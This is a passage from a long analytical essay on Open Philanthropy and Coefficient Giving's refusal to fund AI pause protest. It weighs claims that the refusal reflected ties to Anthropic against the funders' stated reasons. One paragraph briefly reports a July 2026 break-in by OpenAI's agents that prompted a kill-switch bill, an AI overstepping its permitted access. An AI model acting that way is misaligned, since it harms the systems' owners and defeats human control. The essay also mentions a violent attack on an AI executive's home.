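The main funder's attitude can influence people who never deal with it directly. Elmore told forum readers that many of them "took your cues" from Open Philanthropy, and that the people at the top decide who counts as an expert and who is cool. A commenter on PauseAI US's 2024 appeal for donations compared this to a newspaper where junior reporters censor themselves without being told to, because they can guess which stories would hurt their careers. The commenter had worked on climate change, had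 no evidence that this was happening in AI safety, and wanted somebody to fund an investigation. Still, with one funder so dominant, a young researcher has an obvious motive to learn what it likes.

Finally, the lack of support becomes an argument against supporting protest. Elmore complains that effective altruists would not come to her protests and then cited the low turnout to dismiss the whole strategy. She has a point, since a movement without money or help from its natural allies will look weak even if its idea is good. But low turnout could also mean that few people want to join.

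Only Elmore's claim that staff lied to her requires conscious bad faith. The other pressures affect people who believe what they are saying. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) makes this case most carefully. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for a situation in which everyone acts sensibly and gets a result nobody wanted. The essay concerns the fortunes that Anthropic's employees are about to give away, not Open Philanthropy's decision in 2023. It predicts that much of the money will go to groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business, and little to groups such as PauseAI. "Nobody needs to make a phone call," because the donors share colleagues, friends, advisers and an employer.

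The essay also answers the objection that these donors would only be funding what they believe in. It argues that groups that depend on money from Anthropic's staff become less able to say that Anthropic should be restrained, even if they never need to say it. A commenter added that the selection starts earlier, when Anthropic hires people who already believe in its approach.

This last point applies to Open Philanthropy as well, and it makes the accusation harder to prove. A funder that had sought a partnership with OpenAI would have attracted and hired people who already preferred working with the industry, and these people could be unmoved by protest without any ties to Anthropic. The spread of attitudes and the tendency of low turnout to lead to lower turnout can explain why protest stayed small after Open Philanthropy refused to fund it, but not why it refused, because both would follow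 equally from an honest refusal and a biased one.

### What other critics claim

Not all critics who agree with Elmore about the frontier companies make her accusation. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp who wrote the essay Tallinn replied to, calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and faults the safety community for sending them recruits as well as money. In his exchange with Tallinn, he made a narrower claim about conflicts of interest, that investing in an AI company can make it socially harder to criticise the company in public later.

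Ellen also thought that Tallinn's funding priorities, such as speed limits and a global off-switch, were too complicated to put real pressure on companies, which could go along with the proceedings and then undermine them. He wanted money for coalitions of local residents, environmentalists and artists who would block the building of data centres. Tallinn agreed that his published priorities were out of date and passed the criticism to the people revising them. Ellen's charge that funders choose gentle restraints over forceful ones is easier to check than the charge that they refuse to fund protest in order to protect Anthropic, because anyone can read the priorities.

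In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who later co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument about the danger of extinction from AI, accused people in AI safety of hiding their opinions. They thought many of these people privately believed that all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but said so far less loudly than they endorsed policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority in the field, though the two noted that this meant the part of the field around Open Philanthropy. They did not say that Open Philanthropy had refused anyone money to protect its investments.

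The broadest charge came from a former worker at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, who asked on the forum LessWrong for any example of Open Philanthropy's AI work that did not look like a plan to "help Anthropic win the race". Another user listed several grantees, including MATS itself, Redwood Research, a group at New York University and Palisade, which demonstrates the dangers of AI models. The questioner was unsure about Redwood but unimpressed by the others, because many MATS graduates went on to Anthropic, the head of the New York group now worked there, and Palisade's most influential project had embarrassed Meta, a competitor of Anthropic.

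These observations are fair, but Open Philanthropy could hardly pass the questioner's test. A grant counted as a counterexample only if it could not plausibly be part of a strategy to favour Anthropic. Almost any useful safety research will help a company that wants to use it, and will help most the company that wants it most. Even a funder with no connection to Anthropic would fail this test unless it stopped funding technical safety research altogether.

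Of these critics, only Elmore reports a refusal she received herself. The others are interpreting a pattern from outside, so their agreement with her adds little evidence about what happened in 2023.

### The opposite accusation

Other critics conclude from the same ties that Open Philanthropy was paying for too much alarm about AI. In October 2023, a few months after Elmore began her campaign, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks such as RAND, and several of their experts wanted the government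 to require a licence for work on advanced AI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the existing leaders because only some companies could cope with it. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic as likely to benefit and described their links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Raji and other academics quoted in the article also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy.

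Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". He said Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board, had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, giving smaller rivals an advantage. He was right about small companies that plan to stay small. But the rival Anthropic would most like to be rid of is a start-up that hopes to overtake it, and that start-up would eventually have to meet the same rules with much less money.

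Allies of the industry have since made a cruder version of the charge. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has catalogued the groups that effective altruist donors pay to warn about extinction, and in 2023 she put the total at about half a billion dollars. Smith reports that Coefficient's roots in effective altruism have made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overblown.

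These critics often treat the funder and the protesters as parts of one campaign. Elmore told Shapira that Weiss-Blatt quickly blamed PauseAI's rhetoric after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate. Elmore said the man had an account on PauseAI's public chat server, where he had been warned about one gloomy message, and had never finished the steps to become a member. If Coefficient had been funding PauseAI at the time, Coefficient's name would surely have been in the story too.

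Both accusations could be true of a funder that wanted whatever was good for Anthropic, even though they sound contradictory. Such a funder would pay for warnings about powerful AI, which make a company known for caution look attractive to customers and governments. It would support licensing rules and safety tests that a rich company could meet. It would not fund calls for a halt, because a halt would stop Anthropic too. Open Philanthropy's record in 2023 looks roughly like this. It gave millions to institutions whose experts favoured licensing and nothing to Elmore.

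The details fit this theory less well. In June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Ellen complains that Anthropic later lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting people who wanted stricter rules than Anthropic said it wanted. A critic could reply that Clark was only pretending to oppose a policy that would help his company, but on that reasoning nothing Anthropic said could count as evidence against the theory.

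Funding public alarm about AI would also be risky for anyone trying to protect an AI company. In late 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which the following May organised a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Executives at the frontier companies signed it, which may have made them look responsible. But some people who come to believe that AI might kill them will want more than licensing, and some of them join PauseAI.

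A funder with no stake in Anthropic might have made the same choices if it believed that advanced AI was dangerous, that Congress might agree to license it, and that a halt was unachievable. The ties are a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's choices, since one set of critics thought they would lead it to play down the danger and the other thought they would lead it to exaggerate the danger.

### What the accusers have at stake

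The accusers have interests too. Elmore was turned down for funding and competes for the same donors' money as the groups that Coefficient supports. Her forum post accusing Open Philanthropy of lying to her ended with a donation link and a target of $1 million for 2026. Blaming the funder's corruption is more comfortable for her, and better for fundraising, than blaming her own plan. She also gave up her career and a community that she compares to an extended family to take this position, and she would find it painful to conclude that the people who turned her down had simply disagreed with her.

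Ellen warned his readers that his essay was "not a balanced analysis". Politico's academic critics want Congress to focus its limited attention on the problems they study. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made his career in technology investing. These are conflicts of interest too, but they do not show that anyone is wrong.

Readers of Elmore's post raised better objections than doubts about her motives. One suggested a more mundane explanation, that people disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much good safety researchers can do inside the companies, and how likely catastrophe is, and that reasonable people would naturally reach very different views given so much uncertainty. Elmore answered that these only look like simple disagreements to someone who has already accepted effective altruism's assumptions about the industry. The same reader asked for figures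 on what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost, and asked why she was so confident in the approach if she had no such figures. A grantmaker with no family ties to an AI company would ask such questions too.

Another reader doubted that the movement was as hostile as Elmore said, since many of her posts were popular on the forum and PauseAI US had done very well in the forum's donation election, in which users vote on where to send a pool of money. Elmore partly agreed. She thought that younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause, and that her quarrel was with the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. This more precise charge fits the theory about ties better, because the core community is where people have friends and job prospects at Anthropic.

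The thread also gives some reason to doubt Elmore's reading of other people's motives. When one critic told her that her tone was driving away possible supporters, she accused him of "threatening not to care about a problem in the world". Someone who knew him pointed out that he had worked with a member of her staff on a project defending grassroots lobbying of Congress, and was the sort of person she should want to hire. In an earlier thread, she had said that Tallinn let other people choose his fund's grants because of his conflict of interest, and another commenter replied that Tallinn's reasons were mostly unrelated. If she could mistake a supporter for an opponent in public, she could also have mistaken a clumsy or evasive answer from Open Philanthropy for a lie.

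## The funders' case that they judged protest on its merits

Coefficient does not appear to have commented publicly on PauseAI, PauseAI US or protest in general. In September 2026, Berger argued that philanthropists should pay for guardrails on AI because governments move slowly. He said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Protesters could agree with this, but Berger was defending a grant to a research group.

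The funder's defence comes mostly from Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, who led much of its work on AI and have written about it under their own names. Neither appears to have discussed Elmore's request, but they explained how the funder chooses what to support and what they thought about a pause. They make a better case than their critics usually admit.

### Muehlhauser's corrections

The closest thing to an official reply is a list of corrections that Muehlhauser posted in November 2024, some months after he left Anthropic's board. He kept meeting effective altruists who he thought misunderstood what Open Philanthropy funded and why, but his corrections did not mention protest.

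He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, so a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". If the funder rejects nearly everyone, its rejection of one protest group is weak evidence that it dislikes protest. But Elmore bases her suspicion less on the refusal than on the poor reasons she says she got for it. And if a refusal doesn't show why the funder declined, its defenders can't treat the 2023 refusal as a considered judgment about protest.

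Muehlhauser added that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. He ran the AI governance programme, so he was in a position to know. But he gave no example of a wrong guess or of the real reason for a refusal, and readers had to take his word for it.

He also said that Open Philanthropy often did not fund work it thought good, because another funder was a better fit or because the team had different priorities that quarter. His team and its colleagues advised more than twenty donors besides Good Ventures, and over the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks. He added that some groups might prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's "past or present connections to particular grantees, AI companies, etc."

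Muehlhauser accepted that the connections could be a sensible reason for a group to look elsewhere for money, but he did not concede that they had biased anyone. A group that protests at Anthropic's offices might well not want an Anthropic investor to fund it, whatever the investor's motives. But that choice belongs to the group, and Elmore went to Open Philanthropy for help, so the connections evidently did not put her off at the time. If the staff decided for her that she would be better off without their money, then they turned her down because of the ties to AI companies, though for a more respectable reason than the one she alleges. They could have introduced her to another donor, but neither side has said whether anyone offered to.

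An introduction might not have helped much, since Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors declined most of what his team recommended. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still accounted for 95% or more of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so a group that Good Ventures would not fund usually could not get funding. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. By Coefficient's figures, roughly a fifth of its giving in 2025 came from other donors, which suggests that Habryka's estimate was at least becoming out of date.

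In the passage most relevant to protest, Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers mattered most, when they might arrive and what would help. It had therefore put most of its AI money into training people and into basic research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". A pause is a specific intervention, so a grantmaker following this policy could turn down PauseAI US without having any opinion about protest.

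This is the best reason Muehlhauser gives, but he weakens it elsewhere in the same post. He wrote that Open Philanthropy funded many people to develop, debate and advocate for policies, and that its grantees sometimes wanted nearly opposite things. Some pushed for rules that almost every frontier company opposed. A funder that backs many competing camps needs a further reason to exclude the one that wants to stop AI development.

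The discussion under the post shows how much an accurate general statement can omit. Muehlhauser had written that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was urgent, and that his team regularly recommended it to "several funders". A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not named Good Ventures. It was, because Good Ventures had told the staff some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. Muehlhauser said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that good projects were scarcer than money. Still, readers could not have learned from the original post that this restriction existed, or whether Good Ventures had a similar one on protest.

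### Political will and quiet work

In a later comment in the same thread, Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, sounded much more like a protester. Yudkowsky's slogan is that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), everyone dies. Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe some version of this should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk was "the lack of political will". PauseAI's leaders give the same reason for marching.

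He did not expect too much from it because he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people. He credited most of the concrete progress to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, controls on exports of advanced chips, and the companies' scaling policies.

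These two opinions are compatible, because the greatest barrier to a goal is not always the best thing to spend money on. A charity may believe that corruption is the greatest barrier to good hospitals in some country and still pay for nurses, because it knows how to do that. A grantmaker who thinks like Muehlhauser may expect the public to become concerned when AI does something frightening, and doubt that protests would make this happen much sooner. Politicians will then want workable rules, which someone must already have spent years developing, and few other donors will pay for such dull work. He might also worry about backlash, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

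In the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky wrote that exposing worrying AI incidents could easily be the most effective way to build interest in safety standards. A grantmaker who believed that would fund investigators before protesters.

Events in July 2026 mostly support this view. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. On 28 July 1,300 employees of the American frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow down automated AI development. The dates come from Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), a hostile investigation for a Stanford student paper that treats the sequence as a premeditated campaign. Congress had a bill within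 two days of the disclosure, whereas PauseAI had been campaigning for three years. But two nonprofits gave the letter organisational support, and it might not have appeared so soon if nobody had been ready to organise it. That is a reason to fund some campaigners in advance, so that they can use an incident when one happens.

The record of the quiet work is also disputed. One person who answered Muehlhauser guessed, without much confidence, that the efforts he listed had done more harm than good. On this view, the chip controls had helped drive an arms race between the United States and China, and the scaling policies had mostly been ineffectual while delaying regulation that didn't depend on the companies. Even a grantmaker who rejected all of this would have to admit that the benefits of quiet work, like those of protest, were unproven.

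### Karnofsky's support for a pause

Karnofsky set out his position most fully in *We're not ready* (2023), written while he was still at Open Philanthropy. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He meant a global pause, backed by regulation, on work to make general-purpose AI more capable, on building more of the hardware best suited to training it, and on important advances in algorithms. The pause might last for decades, with occasional small steps forward, and would be about as strict as the one PauseAI demands.

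He was much less sure about campaigning for it, because he thought advocates who asked for a full pause might get a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but not work on algorithms and hardware, so progress would be dangerously fast once the ban ended or someone evaded it. If the rules relied on honesty, the most careful developers would stop while the least careful continued.

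Public support matters a great deal in his own examples. He thought an American law against training models beyond the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no sign yet of an international agreement. He thought it would be bad to impose a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably overturn. A popular movement is one of the few things that could make a law with that support more likely than an executive order.

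Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that although he had no settled view on whether he should advocate for any particular policy, "at least someone should be trying it". He thought people would learn a lot, including how feasible it was to mobilise the public. Elmore's request for $85,000 on Manifund that year was for such an experiment, and it is hard to see how someone who agreed with the footnote could have thought the idea not worth investigating. But he was giving his personal views, and by then he was no longer doing much grantmaking.

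Instead, Karnofsky put his efforts into responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's, which could include conditions for a pause. He argued that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all accept such conditions, and that they would be a better foundation for regulation than a demand to stop at once. This was a reasonable bet in 2023. By July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he saw significant good and significant bad in the results. Many people had taken the policies as promises that a company would stop on its own if it couldn't meet its standards. He said that had never been the intention, and that the original design let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead. Anyone who had turned down pause advocacy because they expected scaling policies to bring about a pause by gentler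 means would have had to reconsider.

In the same interview he repeated that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". He added that he said this constantly and that it did not seem to have much effect. He also approved of people trying to frighten the public into supporting strict international regulation and hoped they would succeed, though he thought some of them were quite ineffective.

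These statements make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down because its most influential figure thought a pause was a bad idea. They are also some evidence of his honesty, since an executive protecting his wife's company would not need to keep telling people that its main activity should stop. But it was easy for him to say what he would do if he ruled the world, because saying it did not commit his organisation to anything in the way an $85,000 grant would have.

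### Beliefs that could lead to a refusal

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky differed from the protesters less than one might expect on how likely a catastrophe is, the most obvious belief that could separate funders from protesters. Muehlhauser wrote that his own view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, although he was less certain once he gave weight to other people's opinions. Karnofsky estimated that if such AI came relatively soon, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, was between 10% and 90%.

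The funders think measures short of a halt can remove more of the risk than many protesters believe. A funder who thinks better security and alignment research could cut the risk by half has other good things to fund, whereas someone who thinks such measures are useless should spend everything on demanding a halt, even if the demand will probably fail. In 2025 Karnofsky gave a roughly 50% chance that things would go well even if the world stayed reckless, partly because AI systems of about human ability might do much useful safety research before anyone built more dangerous ones.

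Open Philanthropy had examined some of its assumptions about AI before Anthropic existed. Carlsmith, who joined its research team in 2019, recalls an early summary of the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." That research supports the claim that the funder took the danger seriously. It did less to settle how to respond, because none of the four hypotheses addressed whether the public could be persuaded to stop AI.

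The two sides disagree more sharply about the value of having safety-minded people inside the companies. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a competitive frontier company could reduce risk in ways that nobody else could. It could develop cheap precautions that rivals might copy, attract talented staff by being responsible and so push rivals to compete on safety, and publicly report what its models were doing. He thought that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it withdrew from the race, and that if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow a little, but the loss of their influence would outweigh that benefit.

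His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that this might have been less true around 2019, when there were only a few serious developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed to some extent, but he doubted that a slowdown then would have been large or that anyone would have used the extra time well. Elmore, by contrast, thinks safety staff lend respectability to companies that should not exist. A grantmaker who agreed with Karnofsky would be reluctant to pay for a campaign that tells these people to quit, even if the grantmaker owned no shares in an AI company.

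Funders could also object that a pause would be hard to enforce abroad. Amodei has said he wishes there were five or ten more years before artificial general intelligence, but that rivals in other countries make an enforceable agreement to slow down very hard. A funder who expects any agreement to collapse will see a pause movement as giving the lead to the least scrupulous developer. This is a serious objection to what PauseAI wants, although a movement that failed to win a treaty could still frighten politicians into passing smaller measures. Karnofsky said that the more worried people were, the more pressure there would be for incremental improvements. In the discussion of *We're not ready*, one reader argued that the public could shut the industry down without waiting for governments if it came to see AI research as shameful. Another thought people might support a limit on training but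 not on hardware, because a pause of more than ten years might effectively dismantle Nvidia and cost many jobs.

The remaining disagreement is about whether small protests achieve anything. Open Philanthropy had unusually good evidence on this from farm animal welfare. Karnofsky recalled that when it entered the field, many activists were staging protests with fake blood or handing out leaflets to persuade people to go vegan. It then funded advocates who asked individual companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Ten protesters would show up, the company would dislike the publicity, and it would pledge to make the change. He called this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme so far.

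A funder with that history can't have opposed protest in general. Karnofsky said the small protests worked because the companies could meet the demands cheaply, which also gives an honest reason for turning down Elmore. Cage-free eggs cost a supermarket a little, while a halt would cost Anthropic far more, and ten people outside its offices are unlikely to achieve it. But by the same reasoning, a small protest could win cheaper concessions from an AI company, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers. Karnofsky said that people should consider a similar model for AI. The cage-free campaigns are therefore a better argument against PauseAI's demand than against funding protest.

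PauseAI hopes that small protests will grow into large ones. The animal campaigns offer little evidence that this will work, since they never needed large crowds. For the first half of 2025, PauseAI US planned a protest every quarter, leafleting and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events. A grantmaker would have found it hard to say in advance what would count as success. That is a fair reason to rank the plan below a project with clearer results, but new movements rarely have clear results, so a funder that insists on them will seldom support one early.

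### Bensinger, Alexander and Shlegeris

Many of these disagreements came up in an argument on X in April 2026. It began when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that campaigns for a halt, posted a list of what he thought effective altruists had done wrong about AI risk. He accused "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of applying a double standard by assuming that researchers could make AI safe until proven otherwise, but that governments could not agree to stop it until proven otherwise. He also thought they played down their fears to keep their influence for later. He said that governments had often banned things far less dangerous than superintelligence, and that ordinary people reacted to the danger more sensibly than effective altruists did.

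If Bensinger is right, the funders neglected pause advocacy because of a mistake in reasoning that people with no money in AI can also make, not because they wanted to protect Anthropic.

Scott Alexander replied that Bensinger had misdescribed his opponents. Karnofsky had said he would pause, and Amodei had put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. They did not say that everything except a pause was hopeless, he said, because they did not believe it. Alexander doubted that any government had ever successfully banned something as valuable and as advanced as AI. He wanted the safety movement to try many desperate strategies at once, including a pause. He argued that without safety-minded people in the companies, the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI. The couple of extra years this gave the world would be worthless, because people would be no more aware of the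 danger when it arrived.

He said he would like to support the campaign for a pause but feared that any help would be used for "knifing other safety advocates". This is an ordinary reason to refuse money, and Elmore's public attacks on others in the field make it easy to believe. A funder could also use it as a convenient excuse, because anyone who criticises Anthropic's friends in AI safety can be accused of attacking allies.

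Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and talks regularly with the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, thought both men were confused. He found Bensinger's description reasonably close to Anthropic's leaders but badly wrong about Karnofsky, Carlsmith and their former colleagues, who had spent years thinking through dangers that did not exist yet. He guessed that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5% and that the former Open Philanthropy staff put it higher. He had never felt pressure from them to play down his own fears. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient's money, so he has an interest here, but he also criticised Amodei severely.

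Shlegeris said that he generally favoured AI pauses but thought PauseAI was making a variety of bad strategic choices, including its attacks on other advocates. Someone can therefore want a pause without wanting to fund PauseAI. Another critic, Marcus Abramovitch, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a video of protesters chanting that Anthropic "sucks" and that Amodei was "reckless". He found the chants juvenile and unlikely to win over the people whose cooperation the protesters needed.

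Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he intended and accepted that many of the funder's past and present staff had very reasonable views. Alexander withdrew his suggestion that MIRI was deliberately undermining effective altruists, but kept his complaint about PauseAI. Habryka raised a better objection, that almost none of the people Shlegeris was defending still worked at Coefficient or had any authority there. Habryka guessed that Berger's opinions were closer to Bensinger's description. Shlegeris's testimony is therefore less useful as evidence about Coefficient today than about 2023, when several of these people were still at Open Philanthropy.

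### What sincerity does not settle

Shlegeris may be right that these people said what they believed, but their ties could still have influenced those beliefs. When Wiblin asked Karnofsky about his family's stake in Anthropic, Karnofsky called the worry "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, but he did not expect people to believe him. He advised listeners to ask what a speaker knows and what might distort the speaker's view, and he thought ideology and personal history could distort it as well as money.

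By that advice, the funders' belief that a responsible company at the frontier makes the world safer deserves far more suspicion than their beliefs about whether a ten-person protest can change which eggs a supermarket sells. Nobody's fortune depends much on the egg question. The belief about a responsible company is hard to test, it justifies founding Anthropic, and people with friends, relatives or investments there have strong reasons to want it to be true. Yet Open Philanthropy was already acting on a similar belief in 2017, before Anthropic existed.

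A more practical problem is that none of these statements is about Elmore. Her critics' best argument is that she was the wrong person to lead a protest movement, or ran it badly. Muehlhauser has said he knows specific things that make him doubtful about some groups funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a grantmaker could likewise have had information about Elmore that it would have been unkind to publish. Elmore answers the competence argument in general in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, the forum post in which she accused the staff of lying. She thinks that effective altruists demand rigour from her "to avoid thinking about whether Pause is the right option", because if they can make her look incompetent they can forget about advocacy altogether.

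She is right that these are separate questions, and the distinction matters because of how Coefficient Giving works. Anyone in the world could respond to its *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, but Muehlhauser says that his team also looks for important gaps, outlines organisations that could fill them and recruits founders to run them. If the staff thought that protest was promising but Elmore was not, they could have looked for someone better, and they do not appear to have done so. Doubts about Elmore can explain why she was not funded, but only doubts about protest itself, whatever their source, can explain why nobody else was.

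## The case that donor reputation and research culture explain more

Two of the funder's most persistent critics put little of the blame on Anthropic. Habryka thinks Good Ventures became too worried about Moskovitz's public standing. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, thinks the field's grantmakers come from research and prefer to fund more of it. Both men led organisations that lost the funder's support or never got it, so their grievance is much like Elmore's. But if either is right, Open Philanthropy could have refused her even without personal ties to Anthropic.

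### What Good Ventures dropped

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It told the affected grantees but published no list, so readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pieced one together. Their list included work on wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit through which Habryka runs LessWrong, also lost support, as did several programmes that teach careful reasoning to gifted teenagers.

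Hardly any of this work threatened an AI company. A donor who wanted to protect his Anthropic shares had no reason to stop funding work on shrimp or on wild animals, which Elmore had studied before she turned to AI. Good Ventures pulled out for some other reason, which could also have kept it from funding protest.

Good Ventures said it had grown too fast and taken on too much. Each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The lack of time is believable, since Good Ventures has described itself as having no full-time staff. But Open Philanthropy was already doing the investigating, and one forum reader asked why a grant for digital minds should take more of the donors'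 attention than a grant for technical safety research.

Moskovitz answered many such questions himself, under an account he has since deleted. Habryka had suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that the couple disliked work that hurt their reputation or was weird in ways that caused them problems. Moskovitz said this was basically right, though he thought such work hurt the whole movement as well. Research on digital minds, for example, might make people think that AI safety was about conscious robots, as in the *Terminator* films. He withdrew the answer when readers took him to mean only public relations. He listed other things he was short of, including energy, attention and political influence, and said he was anxious about retribution for his political work.

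His best example came from San Francisco. In 2019 the funder made a grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. Many residents blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although he had not voted for him, and a public statement did little to change their minds. Moskovitz had once proposed giving money to an independent organisation that would choose its own grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for those too.

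A donor with this experience would find PauseAI alarming. Its volunteers speak for themselves in public and on camera, and nobody can check in advance what they will shout. If people blamed him for a district attorney he had not supported, they would certainly blame him for chants at a protest he had funded. Nevertheless, in 2026 he became a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where other people recommend the grants. Either he now worries less about being blamed for what grantees do, or he keeps some control over what his share pays for.

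### Habryka's account of the constraint

In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka dates Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation to mid-2023 or early 2024. He says that from then on a project had to be good and also *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, and that staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could not give the ten-minute explanation that would have made a grant look harmless. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

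Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, conceded part of this when he announced the withdrawals. He told forum readers that staff would face a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. When Habryka said that they would lose the ability to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but not with Habryka's description of the change as huge. He thus accepted that the organisation would sometimes pass over excellent work for reasons other than merit.

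Habryka also thinks the constraint affects what staff believe. Open Philanthropy has to stay on good terms with its main donor, and repeated disagreement would make that harder. He therefore expects its estimates of value to be least accurate where Good Ventures has strong feelings about reputation. A grantmaker might sincerely think poorly of protest without noticing that the donor's preferences had shaped her view. This resembles the argument about ties to Anthropic, except that the bias comes from the donor's dislike of controversy.

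Habryka overstated some of his claims. He wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund AI policy work even slightly right of centre, and Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied that the real boundary was much less strict. Habryka also guessed that Redwood Research could no longer get money. He said he was quite uncertain about this, and Coefficient granted Redwood $36.6 million the following year. The policy may have loosened in between. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, but the announcement did not mention protest.

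In a LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener objected that "concerned about his reputation" was unfair to Moskovitz. The listener thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money did and did not trust Open Philanthropy to judge that for him. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the general account. The distinction matters for protest because Moskovitz would be judging PauseAI on its merits if he avoided it because he thought its campaign was wrong and did not want to be responsible for it, but not if he avoided it for fear of headlines.

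The dates don't fit Habryka's theory well. Elmore approached the staff in 2023, before the change he describes or just as it began. Habryka says that until late that year, staff told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. If so, the staff who said no to Elmore were probably free to recommend her and chose not to. Moskovitz may have become cautious earlier than Habryka noticed, since the collapse of FTX in November 2022 had already hurt the reputation of people linked to effective altruism. Even so, the theory better explains why nobody at Open Philanthropy changed course in 2024 than why the staff first said no.

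The staff may have been cautious without prompting from the donor. Another critic on the forum said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the risks of advanced AI plainly to policymakers. As the critic understood it, the funder considered these people the wrong messengers, often because they were too inexperienced. The critic thought such blocking had become less severe by 2024.

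Habryka's opinion of Karnofsky also fits poorly with the theory that ties to Anthropic were the problem. He thinks Open Philanthropy has been bad for the world on balance, even apart from the limits that Good Ventures imposed, yet he guesses that it would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. Another participant had read about four years of its grants and thought that nearly all those that might help with superintelligence came before Karnofsky left. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, so if ties to Anthropic had caused most of the damage, his departure should have improved matters. Both critics follow the funder closely, though neither was discussing protest.

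### Green-Lowe's count

Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy met congressional staff, helped edit bills and sought press coverage, but did not march. It could not persuade any of the field's main institutional funders to keep it going, and it shut down in 2025. He gave his explanation in seven posts that spring and summer. In his overview of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he says the opening post was partly a fundraiser for the group.

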